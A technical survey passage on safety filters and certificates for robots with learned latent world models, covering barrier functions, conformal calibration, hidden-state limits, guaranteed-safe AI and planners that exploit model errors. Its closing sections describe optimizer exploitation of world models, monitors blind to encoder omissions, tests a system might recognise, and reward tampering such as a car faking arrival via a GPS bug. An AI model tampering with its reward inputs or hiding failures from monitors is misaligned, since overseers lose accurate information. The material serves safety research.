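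3. A failure classifier ℓ(z), trained on images that people have labelled, outputs a negative number for a failure and a positive one otherwise.
4. A safety value V(z) estimates the lowest ℓ the robot will reach if it does its best to stay safe from now on.
5. Before the robot executes an action a, the filter computes V(f(z, a)). If this exceeds a small threshold ε, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise a fallback policy takes over and picks the safest action it knows.

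The safety value satisfies a Bellman recursion, an equation that computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

This recursion keeps the minimum instead of adding up rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning does, so V is negative if even the best actions eventually lead to failure. Reinforcement learning inside the world model finds V and the fallback policy together, using a slightly discounted version of the equation that has a unique solution.

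Suppose ℓ is 250 °C minus the pan's temperature. The pan heats by 15 °C per minute on the burner, and by 10 °C in the first minute after the robot lifts it, before it starts to cool. At 245 °C the pan is still within the limit, but it will reach 255 °C even if the robot lifts it at once, so V is −5. At 230 °C, lifting it leads to a peak of 240 °C, so V is 10. If the policy proposes another minute on the burner at 230 °C, the filter computes a value of −5 for the next state and makes the robot lift the pan immediately.

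A filter of this kind can prevent spills, but it may also stop the robot from completing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) tested one on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The robot spilled sweets in 62% of trials without a filter. With the filter it never spilled any, but it failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials.

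Their alternative picks an action that is close to the one the policy proposed but doesn't lower the safety value too quickly. This requires a safety value that changes gradually, whereas a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels tends to jump at the boundary of failure. When they penalized such jumps in training, the robot again had no spills and lifted the bag safely in 80% of trials, compared with 38% without the penalty.

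### Dangers the camera doesn't show

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested what happens when the danger is harder to see in a photograph than a spill is. In the first task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and has to lift it before the wax overheats. One filter received only ordinary camera images, and the other also received infrared images. The failure labels for both filters came from the infrared images, so both learned from direct evidence of temperature.

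The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the camera-only filter left it on the hot plate in 17 of 20.

A simulated version suggests why. A small vehicle drives across a hot plate, and the camera shows that it has burnt only after it leaves the plate. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle parked on the plate, which hides a burn without preventing it. In the simulated futures where the vehicle stays put, the classifier never detects a failure, so the recursion assigns them a high safety value. Driving off gets a lower value because it might reveal a burn. With infrared images, the filter learned to accelerate off the plate before the vehicle overheated.

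In the second task, a robot tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice. The camera can show spilled rice, but not whether any is in the bottle. A touch sensor gives some indication of that. Kim and colleagues had the robot tilt a filled bottle 50 times. For many of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model predicted a lower risk than a model that also used touch.

Kim and colleagues distinguish two problems:

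- An estimation gap means that the latent state doesn't determine whether a violation is happening now. The wax task has this gap because hot and overheated wax can look alike.
- A prediction gap means that the latent state can show a violation once it happens but not reliably predict it. The rice task has this gap.

Because of the prediction gap, a filter needs a latent state that determines V as well as ℓ. The goal quantity "rice on the table" is constant on fibers, as required, since the camera shows it. But before the robot pours, a full bottle and an empty one lie in the same fiber, and tilting is dangerous only if the bottle is full. No function of that latent state can therefore give the correct safety value for both.

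Overall scores can hide this gap. Across all 16-step sequences in the rice test, the camera-only model and the model with touch predicted the outcome almost equally well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.988 and 0.991. But where the two disagreed, the camera-only model was wrong about 75% of the time.

### Measuring what the sensors reveal

To detect an estimation gap before the robot runs, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

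I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before the observation. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I by H(Y) gives the fraction of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 if it gives no information about the label to 1 if it determines the label completely.

The true H(Y | X) is unknown, so they train a linear classifier on the output of the frozen encoder and use its average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy. This error can't be lower than H(Y | X), apart from sampling error, so the result is a lower bound on the information. For the wax task they found:

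| Measure | Camera | Infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.801 |
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 |

The camera scores slightly worse on plain accuracy, but a classifier can have high accuracy without removing any uncertainty. If 85% of images show safe wax, a classifier that always outputs "safe" is right 85% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe images and the accuracy on unsafe ones, would give that classifier 0.5. Mutual information also takes confidence into account. A classifier that assigns a 51% probability to the right answer is as accurate as one that assigns 99%, but it leaves much more uncertainty.

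The estimates are rough because they come from only four test recordings and because a linear classifier may miss information that a more flexible one would find. A low value therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the camera can't show the danger.

### Extra sensors during training only

Fitting every robot with an infrared camera may be impractical, so Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that needs infrared images only during training. Its encoder receives only ordinary images, but its decoder has to reconstruct the infrared images too. To do this well, the model has to learn how visible features and the robot's actions relate to temperature.

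The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 15% of trials for the model trained on ordinary images alone. But its encoder's output still reduced uncertainty about the label by only about 15%, because the extra training can't add information to ordinary images. The training probably taught the model that lifting the pan cools the wax and leaving the pan in place heats it, although the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from better latent states or better dynamics.

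The filter chose the right action but did not time it precisely. On the brightness scale of the infrared images, where failure begins at 0.75, the filter with an infrared camera intervened at 0.695 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.073. The one that had infrared only in training intervened at 0.522 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.208. It often lifted the pan long before it needed to, which in a kitchen could keep the pan safe but leave a steak under-browned.

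In *PIGDreamer*, Huang reports that giving a reinforcement learning agent's world model privileged information during training improved both safety and performance when the agent's sensors showed only part of the state.

### Calibrating the threshold

If a model underestimates the danger, designers can also lower the predicted risk at which the filter intervenes. Conformal calibration chooses this threshold from recorded failures. Suppose nine action sequences caused a spill, and the model had predicted these spill probabilities for them:

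0.05, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95

The designers want the filter to accept at most 20% of the sequences that cause a spill. They have nine recordings, and 0.2 × (9 + 1) = 2, so they take the second-lowest score, 0.30, as the threshold. The filter then accepts a sequence only if its predicted spill probability is below that threshold.

The next sequence that would cause a spill adds a tenth score to the existing nine. If all ten arise under the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. The filter accepts the sequence only if its score is one of the two lowest, which has a probability of 2/10.

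The argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate. A worse model gives some real spills very low scores, which lowers the threshold, so the filter blocks more actions that are harmless.

Kim and colleagues used 50 spills and a target of 12%. Since 0.12 × 51 is 6.12, which rounds down to 6, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. It was 0.24 for the model with touch and only 0.02 for the camera-only model. They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

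| Filter | Spilled from the full bottle | Allowed to pour from the empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target, but the camera-only filter did so by stopping nearly everything. It let the robot pour about as often from the full bottle as from the empty one, as one would expect if it couldn't tell them apart.

The number of recorded failures limits how strict the target can be. With n failures, the lowest miss rate designers can target is 1/(n + 1), or about 2% for 50 spills. To promise that the filter misses at most one dangerous action in a thousand, they would have to record 999 failures, which is feasible for rice spills but not for kitchen fires.

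The promise also applies to the average over all kinds of failure. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a block that appears only in the camera images. They calibrated several filters to miss 2% of dangerous actions. A filter on the world model's own latent state accepted 1.8% of dangerous actions overall, but 15.3% of those in which the block was the danger, because the encoder had left the block out of the latent state. The filter also refused 30% of safe actions.

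Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little. A filter using a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels did much better, accepting 2.9% of the dangerous actions involving the block and refusing 16% of safe actions. This suggests that when the planner's latent state omits something that matters for safety, building a second latent state may be easier than repairing the first.

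A fixed threshold can't respond if the world model becomes less accurate while the robot is working. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) therefore adjusts the filter's caution at each step. It measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new observation. Recent errors set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it finds within that radius.

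Cao and Bansal tested this in 480 runs on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the model received outdated images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. But the method can detect only errors that show up in the encoder's output. If the encoder can't detect that a pan is overheating, the method may never catch a wrong temperature prediction. They also note that their guarantee assumes new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter starts taking recovery actions that those runs didn't contain.

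### Limits given by an example image

All these filters enforce a limit that the designers chose before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify one after training, with a photograph of what must not happen. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent state z_c, and the filter treats every state similar enough to z_c as a failure. During training, any image in the world model's dataset can serve as the photograph, so a single safety value function V(z; z_c) covers many limits.

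This is the reverse of planning towards a goal image, and the comparison likewise includes irrelevant details of the photograph, such as lighting. Agrawal and colleagues therefore use labels based on where the objects are to train a small network that transforms latent states before comparing them. On a simulated car, this raised the filter's balanced accuracy at recognizing unsafe states from 0.755 to 0.942. A filter trained for one fixed limit reached 0.965 on that limit.

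The researchers also tested AnySafe on a real arm that sweeps small objects across a table. Less than 2% of the time, the objects came closer to the forbidden region than the threshold allows. For comparison, the researchers had trained separate filters, each for one fixed region. When the forbidden region lay between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did.

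Conformal calibration sets the similarity threshold for a violation, using pairs of images that people judge to show the same violation. The resulting guarantee covers recognizing a violation but not avoiding it, because the filter applies the threshold to a safety value that reinforcement learning only approximates. The method also needs detailed position labels and was tested only with example images like those in the training data.

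Even with perfect calibration, the example given to the filter has to show what makes the situation dangerous. A photograph of an overheated iron pan doesn't show its temperature, so a filter given that photograph would also forbid the same pan at a safe temperature.

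## When does a guarantee on the latent state hold in the world?

Conformal calibration limits how often a filter misses a danger on average. Control engineers often want a stronger guarantee, a proof that a robot that starts in a safe state will never leave the safe states. Such proofs take much more computation as the number of state variables grows, which is a reason to do them on a small latent state instead. The proof then applies to the latent state, and extending it to the pan requires further assumptions.

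Let q(s) now measure true safety, so that q(s) ≥ 0 whenever the world state s is safe. For the pan, q is 250 °C minus its temperature. A certificate is a function β of the latent state that never overstates true safety:

β(z) ≤ q(s) for every reachable state s whose latent state is z.

A state is reachable if the robot's own controller can take it there from a permitted starting state. Whenever β(z) ≥ 0, the real state is safe. Since β has a single value on each fiber (the set of real states that share a latent state), it can't exceed the lowest q in that fiber. If iron pans between 120 °C and 280 °C share a latent state, β can be at most −30 for that latent state, and the robot has to treat all of the pans as overheated.

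### The margin for model error

A certificate concerns the present moment. To cover the future, engineers use a barrier function, which may fall no faster than in proportion to its own value:

dβ/dt ≥ −αβ

Suppose β is 250 °C minus the temperature that the robot reads from its latent state, and α is 0.1 per minute. The pan may then heat by at most 5 °C per minute at 200 °C, by at most 1 °C per minute at 240 °C, and not at all at 250 °C, so β never drops below zero.

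The designers can check this condition only on the latent model. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out what happens if the model is slightly wrong. Let γ be the largest difference, anywhere in the relevant region, between the rate at which the latent state really changes and the rate the model predicts. Let L be the most that β can change per unit of latent state. On the real system,

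dβ/dt ≥ −αβ − Lγ.

Now β can drop below zero, but no further than −Lγ/α, where the right-hand side is zero. If L is 1 and the model misjudges the pan's heating by at most 0.5 °C per minute, the margin is 0.5/0.1 = 5 °C. The designers can protect the 250 °C limit by enforcing a limit of 245 °C.

In a simulation, a car had to stay at least 4.5 units away from another car. The latent state held the cars' relative position and the first car's heading, three numbers instead of six. The latent model left out a disturbance that could push the cars together at a speed of up to 1. With α = 2 and L = 1, the margin was 0.5, so the filter enforced a minimum distance of 5. With the disturbance at full strength, the car still reached its goal without breaking the 4.5 limit.

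Lutkus and colleagues wrote this encoder by hand, and its latent state contains the distance between the cars, so q is constant on every fiber. For encoders that merge safe and unsafe states, their theorem covers only latent states that no unsafe state maps to. The theorem is therefore correct for any encoder, but it may cover no latent states at all. The bound also requires the worst-case model error, which is hard to establish for a neural network. In an experiment with a learned encoder, Lutkus and colleagues estimated this error on a grid of states, which they acknowledge is not rigorous verification. They leave control from camera images to future work.

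### A perfect model of an incomplete state

The number γ measures only errors in predicting z. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, constructed a system in which γ is exactly zero and true safety still falls without limit. It has two state variables, and the encoder keeps only x₁:

z = x₁

dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = x₁ − a·x₂

q = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂

The hidden variable x₂ could be the heat of a fire smouldering behind the stove, where the camera can't see it. If a is negative, x₂ grows by itself. Take a = −0.1 per second, keep the action u at zero, and start two runs at x₁ = 0 that differ only in x₂:

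| Time | Latent state in both runs | True safety if x₂ starts at 0 | True safety if x₂ starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 30 s | 0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 60 s | 0 | 1 | −19.2 |
| 90 s | 0 | 1 | −404 |

The latent model dz/dt = u is exact. The function β = 1 − z equals 1 throughout both runs and satisfies the barrier condition for every α. But it overstates safety in the run with the fire, so it isn't a certificate. No other function of z is a certificate either, because true safety eventually falls below any value the function assigns to z = 0.

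The example doesn't contradict Lutkus and colleagues' theorem. Every fiber here contains unsafe states, so their theorem certifies nothing.

A monitor that reads only the latent states and the actions can't detect the fire either. It receives the same input in both runs, so it has to produce the same output, however much history it stores. This is also true of monitors that check the world model's accuracy, such as Cao and Bansal's filter, because the model's predictions are perfect in both runs. No threshold can separate two identical scores, so detecting the fire requires changing what the encoder keeps rather than moving the filter's threshold.

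The construction needs x₂ to be hidden, unstable and able to reduce safety without limit. If x₂ lacks any one of these properties, the problem can be avoided.

Suppose x₂ is only partly hidden because it affects x₁, so that dx₁/dt = u + c·x₂. The robot can then compute x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c from how its latent state changes. This works badly if c is small. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate of change becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂.

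Suppose instead that x₂ is hidden but stable, so that a is positive. It then stays within a bounded range. Mootz and colleagues held x₁ at 0.5 and let x₂ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier 1 − z is 0.5 in every case, while the lowest true safety depends on a:

| Stability a of the hidden variable | Barrier value | Lowest true safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
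| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 or negative | 0.5 | No lower limit |

With a = 0.25, the system still becomes unsafe even though the hidden variable is stable. Stability keeps the error finite, but the designers have to find out how large it is.

Finally, a certificate can exist even when x₂ is hidden and unstable, if its effect on q is bounded. For example, if the formula for q contains 0.5·tanh(x₂), which never exceeds 0.5, instead of 0.5x₂, then β = 0.5 − z is a certificate, even though x₂ still grows unnoticed. Many physical quantities have such limits. A pan can't get hotter than the flame under it, roughly 1,900 °C, so a certificate for its temperature exists even if the latent state contains nothing about temperature. But the certificate's value could be as low as −1,650 everywhere, in which case it could never be used to show that a pan is safe.

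### The margin for merged states

For the cases in between, Mootz and colleagues add a second margin to the one for model error. Pick one reachable reference state s_z in each fiber. The fiber defect is the most by which true safety can be lower elsewhere in the same fiber:

D(z) = the largest value of q(s_z) − q(s) over reachable states s in the fiber of z.

Let D̄ be the largest defect of any reachable fiber. Suppose β satisfies the barrier condition on the latent model and doesn't overstate safety at the reference states, so β(z) ≤ q(s_z). If β starts at −Lγ/α or above, then at every later time

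q(s) ≥ β(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

The proof combines three facts. Lutkus and colleagues' argument shows that β never drops below −Lγ/α. The reference state of the current fiber is at least as safe as β indicates, and the actual state is at most D(z) less safe than the reference state.

In the example with a = 0.8, we use the state with x₂ = 0 as the reference. Its true safety is 0.5 and the worst reachable state has x₂ = 0.8, so the defect is 0.4. The bound β − D = 0.1 equals the lowest true safety in the table.

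Suppose the kitchen robot's encoder takes in ten minutes of images and captures how long a pan has been over the flame, but not how thick the pan is. A thin pan may be 20 °C hotter than the reference pan with the same latent state. With the 5 °C for model error added, the bound guarantees only that the pan stays below 275 °C. To guarantee 250 °C, the designers have to enforce 225 °C and recheck that the robot can keep to the lower limit.

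The defect depends on the worst reachable state, which nobody can identify for a real kitchen. If the hidden variables settle down at a known rate, we can bound the defect without examining each fiber. Suppose the hidden variables start within V of zero, the difference between any two hidden states shrinks at rate a, and the rest of the system pushes the hidden variables by at most κ. They then stay within V + κ/a of zero, so two states in the same fiber are at most twice that far apart. Multiplying this maximum separation by the most that q can change per unit of distance bounds the defect. In the example with a = 0.8, the bound is 2 × 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) = 1.425, more than three times the true defect of 0.4.

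### When a linear system admits a certificate

For linear systems, we can use the tools from the section on sensors to determine whether a certificate can exist. Let z = Cx, where C now describes the sensors and the encoder together, and let N be the set of differences in x that never affect z. Some hidden patterns in N die out and others grow. Let q be a constant plus w·x. Mootz and colleagues call q safety-detectable if w·d = 0 for every growing hidden pattern d, which means that hidden patterns may grow as long as they don't affect safety.

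The theorem assumes that the starting states and the visible part of the state are bounded, and that every hidden pattern grows or dies out exponentially. If q is safety-detectable, the defect is finite, and every barrier that meets the conditions of the transfer bound protects the real system up to a finite margin. If q is not safety-detectable, no continuous function of z is a certificate, provided the robot can start anywhere in some small region around a state from which q doesn't rise without limit.

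The proof of the negative half compares three runs. The first starts at such a state, and the other two start at that state plus and minus a tiny amount of a growing pattern d that affects q. The difference never shows up in z, so the controller takes the same actions in all three runs. As the difference grows, q in one or the other of the shifted runs falls further below its course in the first run. A certificate has to stay below q in both shifted runs, so it would have to fall without limit, which a continuous function can't do on a bounded set of latent states.

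The encoder in the earlier balancing robot example kept the motor's speed and discarded the pole's lean, so a limit on the speed is safety-detectable but a limit on the lean isn't. A better controller doesn't change this, even if it remembers every previous latent state. Designers can test for safety-detectability before they train a controller or a barrier, but only if they know the matrices, which they usually don't for a trained network.

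The theorem leaves out hidden patterns that neither grow nor die out, which are common. A cart's position is one example. Mootz and colleagues simulated a pole on a cart with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is or how fast it rolls, so the latent model can be exact. In one run the cart started at rest in the middle of a 4 m track, and in another it started 1.5 m from the middle, rolling outwards at 0.5 m/s. The latent states were identical throughout, but the cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in the first run and off the other end after 1.8 seconds in the second.

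### Encoders trained to keep the cart's position

Mootz and colleagues then trained encoders for the same cart and pole. Each compressed the four state variables into two, and each learned to make its latent state predictable and to let a linear controller imitate an expert. Half of the encoders had an additional training term, a safety-readout loss:

(R·z − p)²

where p is the cart's true position and R is a linear readout. The term asks only that the quantity in the safety limit be recoverable from z. There were 30 training runs of each type, and the encoders of both types imitated the expert equally well. All but one of the 60 encoders then kept the cart on the track when their latent state controlled it.

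For the 59 successful ones, the researchers estimated the model-error margin and the fiber defect. They call the resulting bound vacuous if the two together exceed the barrier's maximum value, because the bound then doesn't guarantee safety anywhere on the track. True safety in this test is 1 − |p|/2, with p in metres.

| | Plain encoders | Encoders with safety-readout loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the position readout | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
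| Average model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median fiber defect | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Non-vacuous bounds | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Model error gave no reason to prefer the encoders with a usable bound, since their error was, if anything, larger. The fiber defect completely separated these encoders from the rest. A defect of 0.80 corresponds to 1.6 m of track. With some plain encoders, a cart near the middle and a cart 1.5 m away had almost the same latent state.

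The counts in the last row are for α = 4. A slower rate makes the model-error margin larger. At α = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the safety-readout loss had a non-vacuous bound. No plain encoder had one at any of the four rates tested.

These estimates come from recorded runs, which can miss the worst state in a fiber, so they don't certify anything. They also don't mean that the plain encoders controlled the cart less safely, since 29 of 30 kept it on the track. The one that failed illustrates the danger, because the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier still had a value of 0.26. The remedy, the safety-readout loss, needs the true position as a training label. For the iron pan, it would need a thermometer during training and a camera history with enough evidence of the temperature.

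### Measuring merged states with labels alone

Robot recordings often don't include the true state, only a label for whether each action ended safely. The fiber defect is of little use for such recordings. If q is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, the defect is 1 whenever even one fiber contains both, so nearly every encoder gets the same score. Latent states are also continuous, so two recorded moments almost never fall in exactly the same fiber.

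In the maze study from the previous section, Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose 100 safe actions and 10 unsafe ones fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 9 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action must refuse every action in B and C, including 60 of the 100 safe actions. It doesn't need to refuse any other cells. The overlap, here 60%, is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse. The same reasoning applies to any number of cells.

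With 900 cells, the three designs in the maze compared as follows. A scene pair is two scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same push is dangerous in one and safe in the other. The last three columns are for trained filters calibrated to miss 2% of dangerous actions.

| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs judged correctly | Reachable goals reached |
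|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 0% | 39% |
| The world model's own training | 94–96% | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| A separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 86% | 72% |

The planner's encoder mapped the two scenes in a pair to almost the same point. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the filter on the separate encoder, those shares fell to 6% and 1%.

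The overlap is better for ranking these latent states than for predicting what a filter will do. The trained filters take the latent state as input rather than its cell, and they may miss a few dangers, which is how the first one could refuse 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells, the separate encoder's overlap fell to 37%. The ranking comes from one environment and one world model.

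### Proofs relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose basing AI safety as a whole on proofs about a world model. The world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in a highly capable system, because testers may overlook a failure and the system may recognize that it is being tested.

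"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" offers a guarantee that holds "with respect to the world model". The paper ranks world models by how much safety each type would provide. A trained black-box simulator, which is what most latent world models are, ranks just above having no model at all. Near the top are models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws, meaning that they allow for everything the world can do. The paper also ranks specifications, and one option in the middle of that scale is a rule written in logic whose basic terms are neural networks that link human concepts to physical states.

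Suppose the kitchen robot's rule is "never overheated(z)", where "overheated" is a trained network, and a verifier proves that the robot obeys it in the latent world model. The proof establishes that, in the model, the controller never reaches a latent state that the network classifies as overheated. This serves the same purpose as checking the barrier condition, and it covers every latent state rather than a sample. However, γ and D̄ compare the model with the world, so a proof about the model alone can't establish either. In the system with the hidden fire, for example, a verifier could correctly prove that 1 − z stays positive.

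Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate that models will be wrong and suggest several safeguards. One is to require the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution. A sound model of the kitchen would have to allow for a fire behind the stove, and the proof would then correctly fail. However, someone has to establish that the model is sound, which for a learned encoder means knowing which world states it merges.

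Another safeguard is to include the model's error rate in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan that provably works for n steps succeeds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The value of ε has to come from outside the proof, and errors in predicting z are the wrong evidence for it, since in the fire example they would suggest that ε is zero.

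They also recommend monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a backup controller when observations don't match the model's predictions. The impossibility result applies to monitors that read only z and the actions. A monitor that reads the raw images, or a signal the encoder never receives, such as a smoke detector's, can still detect what the encoder discards.

Dalrymple later directed a programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it has £59 million, and its proof certificates are meant to verify that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification". The programme has changed since 2024 and now concentrates on tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general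 AI models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to fund a team to train specialized ones. The programme originally aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Ammann, considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

The programme focuses first on cybersecurity, with a formally verified firewall as one possible demonstration. The gap between model and world is easier to manage there, because the state of a program is exactly defined and no encoder has to estimate it from images. Ammann also wants to extend the methods to physical systems such as power grids and medical devices. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully.

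For a robot with a learned latent state, the encoder is one of those assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise says that a formal proof's value as evidence depends partly on how well the verified model matches the actual system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn verifiable world models as they go, and points to existing methods for measuring a learned model's abstraction error. The cart experiments suggest that such a measure should cover both how well the model predicts and how much safety varies among the states that the encoder merges.

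Designers can also define the limit on a physical quantity instead of on the latent state. Dalrymple and colleagues note that safety can sometimes be specified for a whole system even when nobody can specify what its perception module should do. The kitchen robot's designers could write the 250 °C limit in degrees and prove that the controller stays within it in a hand-built model of how pans heat up. The only assumption the proof would need about the encoder is that its temperature estimate is never off by more than a stated amount, which the designers could test with a thermometer.

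## What happens when the agent optimizes its own latent objective?

A thermometer test during ordinary cooking measures how far off the robot's temperature estimate usually is. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value out of many, so it tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. The temperature estimate can therefore be accurate on average and still be badly wrong for the plans the robot carries out.

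### How selection favours errors

Suppose a planner compares N plans that are all equally good, and the estimate of each plan's value has an independent standard normal error. The errors average zero, so the estimate for a random plan is right on average. The planner, however, picks the plan with the largest error. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the formula for the expected size of that error:

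N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The result is about 1.5 standard deviations for ten plans and 3.2 for 1,000. If a temperature readout is typically off by 5 °C and 1,000 plans would all heat the pan to 250 °C, the plan that looks coolest has an estimated temperature of about 234 °C.

The effect is known as the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* quotes the example Smith and Winkler used to introduce it in 2006, in which the best-looking of only three equally good options appears 0.85 standard deviations better than it is.

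Correlated errors weaken the effect. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the shared part of the error shifts all the estimates equally and doesn't affect which plan is chosen. The expected overestimate for 1,000 plans falls to 3.2·√(1 − ρ), or about 1.0 when ρ is 0.9. This helps a planner that only ranks plans, but not one that must respect a fixed limit. A readout that is 20 °C too low for every plan still ranks them perfectly, but it lets the robot overheat the pan.

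Real differences in value help too. Simulations in Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) show that the expected overestimate shrinks as the true values lie further apart. If the true values are normally distributed with standard deviation τ and the errors have standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate of the winner among 1,000 plans is

3.2 σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

With τ = 3σ, this is about 1.0σ. The winner's true value is then 9.2σ above average, close to the best plan's 9.7σ, so choosing by a noisy estimate can work very well. It is less reliable late in a search, when the planner has already discarded the bad plans. The remaining candidates differ little in true value, so most of the difference between their estimates is error.

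A neural network may also make extreme errors much more often than a normal distribution implies. Suppose a model estimates the value of 999 plans in 1,000 exactly and overestimates the remaining one by 10 units. Its average error is only 0.01, but a planner that samples 9,000 plans will almost certainly find an overestimated one and prefer it.

### Errors of prediction and errors of encoding

An estimate can go wrong in the simulated future or in the reading of the real one. Let ẑ be the latent state that the world model predicts for the end of a plan, s′ the world state to which the plan really leads, and z′ = h(g(s′)) the latent state that the encoder computes there. The total error of the readout is then

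r(ẑ) − q(s′) = [r(ẑ) − r(z′)] + [r(z′) − q(s′)].

The first bracket is the error from the learned dynamics. The robot can measure it after acting, because it then has both ẑ and z′. The second bracket is the difference between the readout and the world, which the robot can't measure without separate evidence about q. If the robot steers towards states where the second bracket is large, its own observations will show no sign of the error.

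### Planners that exploit the dynamics

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied prediction errors by executing a planner's current plan after every round of its search. In their main test, a simulated agent has to pass through a door into another room. The planner searches the same way as V-JEPA 2's, considering 300 action sequences per round and keeping the best 30. Its plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after round 30 failed on 64 of the 122 problems that the plan had solved after at least one round.

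In round 10, the difference between two candidates' true costs was on average 85% of the difference between their predicted costs. By round 20 it was only 44%, so the planner was selecting mostly for model error, as expected once little real difference between candidates remains.

This model had an unusual flaw. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the position labels recorded only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the planner exploited this with oversized actions. Fine-tuning on corrected labels raised success to 82%. Other models had the problem too, but usually to a lesser degree. In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

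In a block-pushing example from *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, the planner's actions achieved a lower latent cost than an expert's (4.40 against 4.75), and its largest action was 2.3 times the expert's. The paper adds a second goal term, which decodes the predicted latent state ẑ into physical quantities and compares them with the goal. Together with better starting guesses, a gradient-based search and limits on actions, this term raised mean success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%. It penalizes plans whose predicted end state is close to the goal in latent distance but not in the decoded quantities. But both terms depend on ẑ, so a plan can satisfy both if the dynamics model predicts an end state that won't happen.

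### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also produce encoding errors. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function. The agent leaves the reward function alone but changes how the function's inputs relate to the world. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

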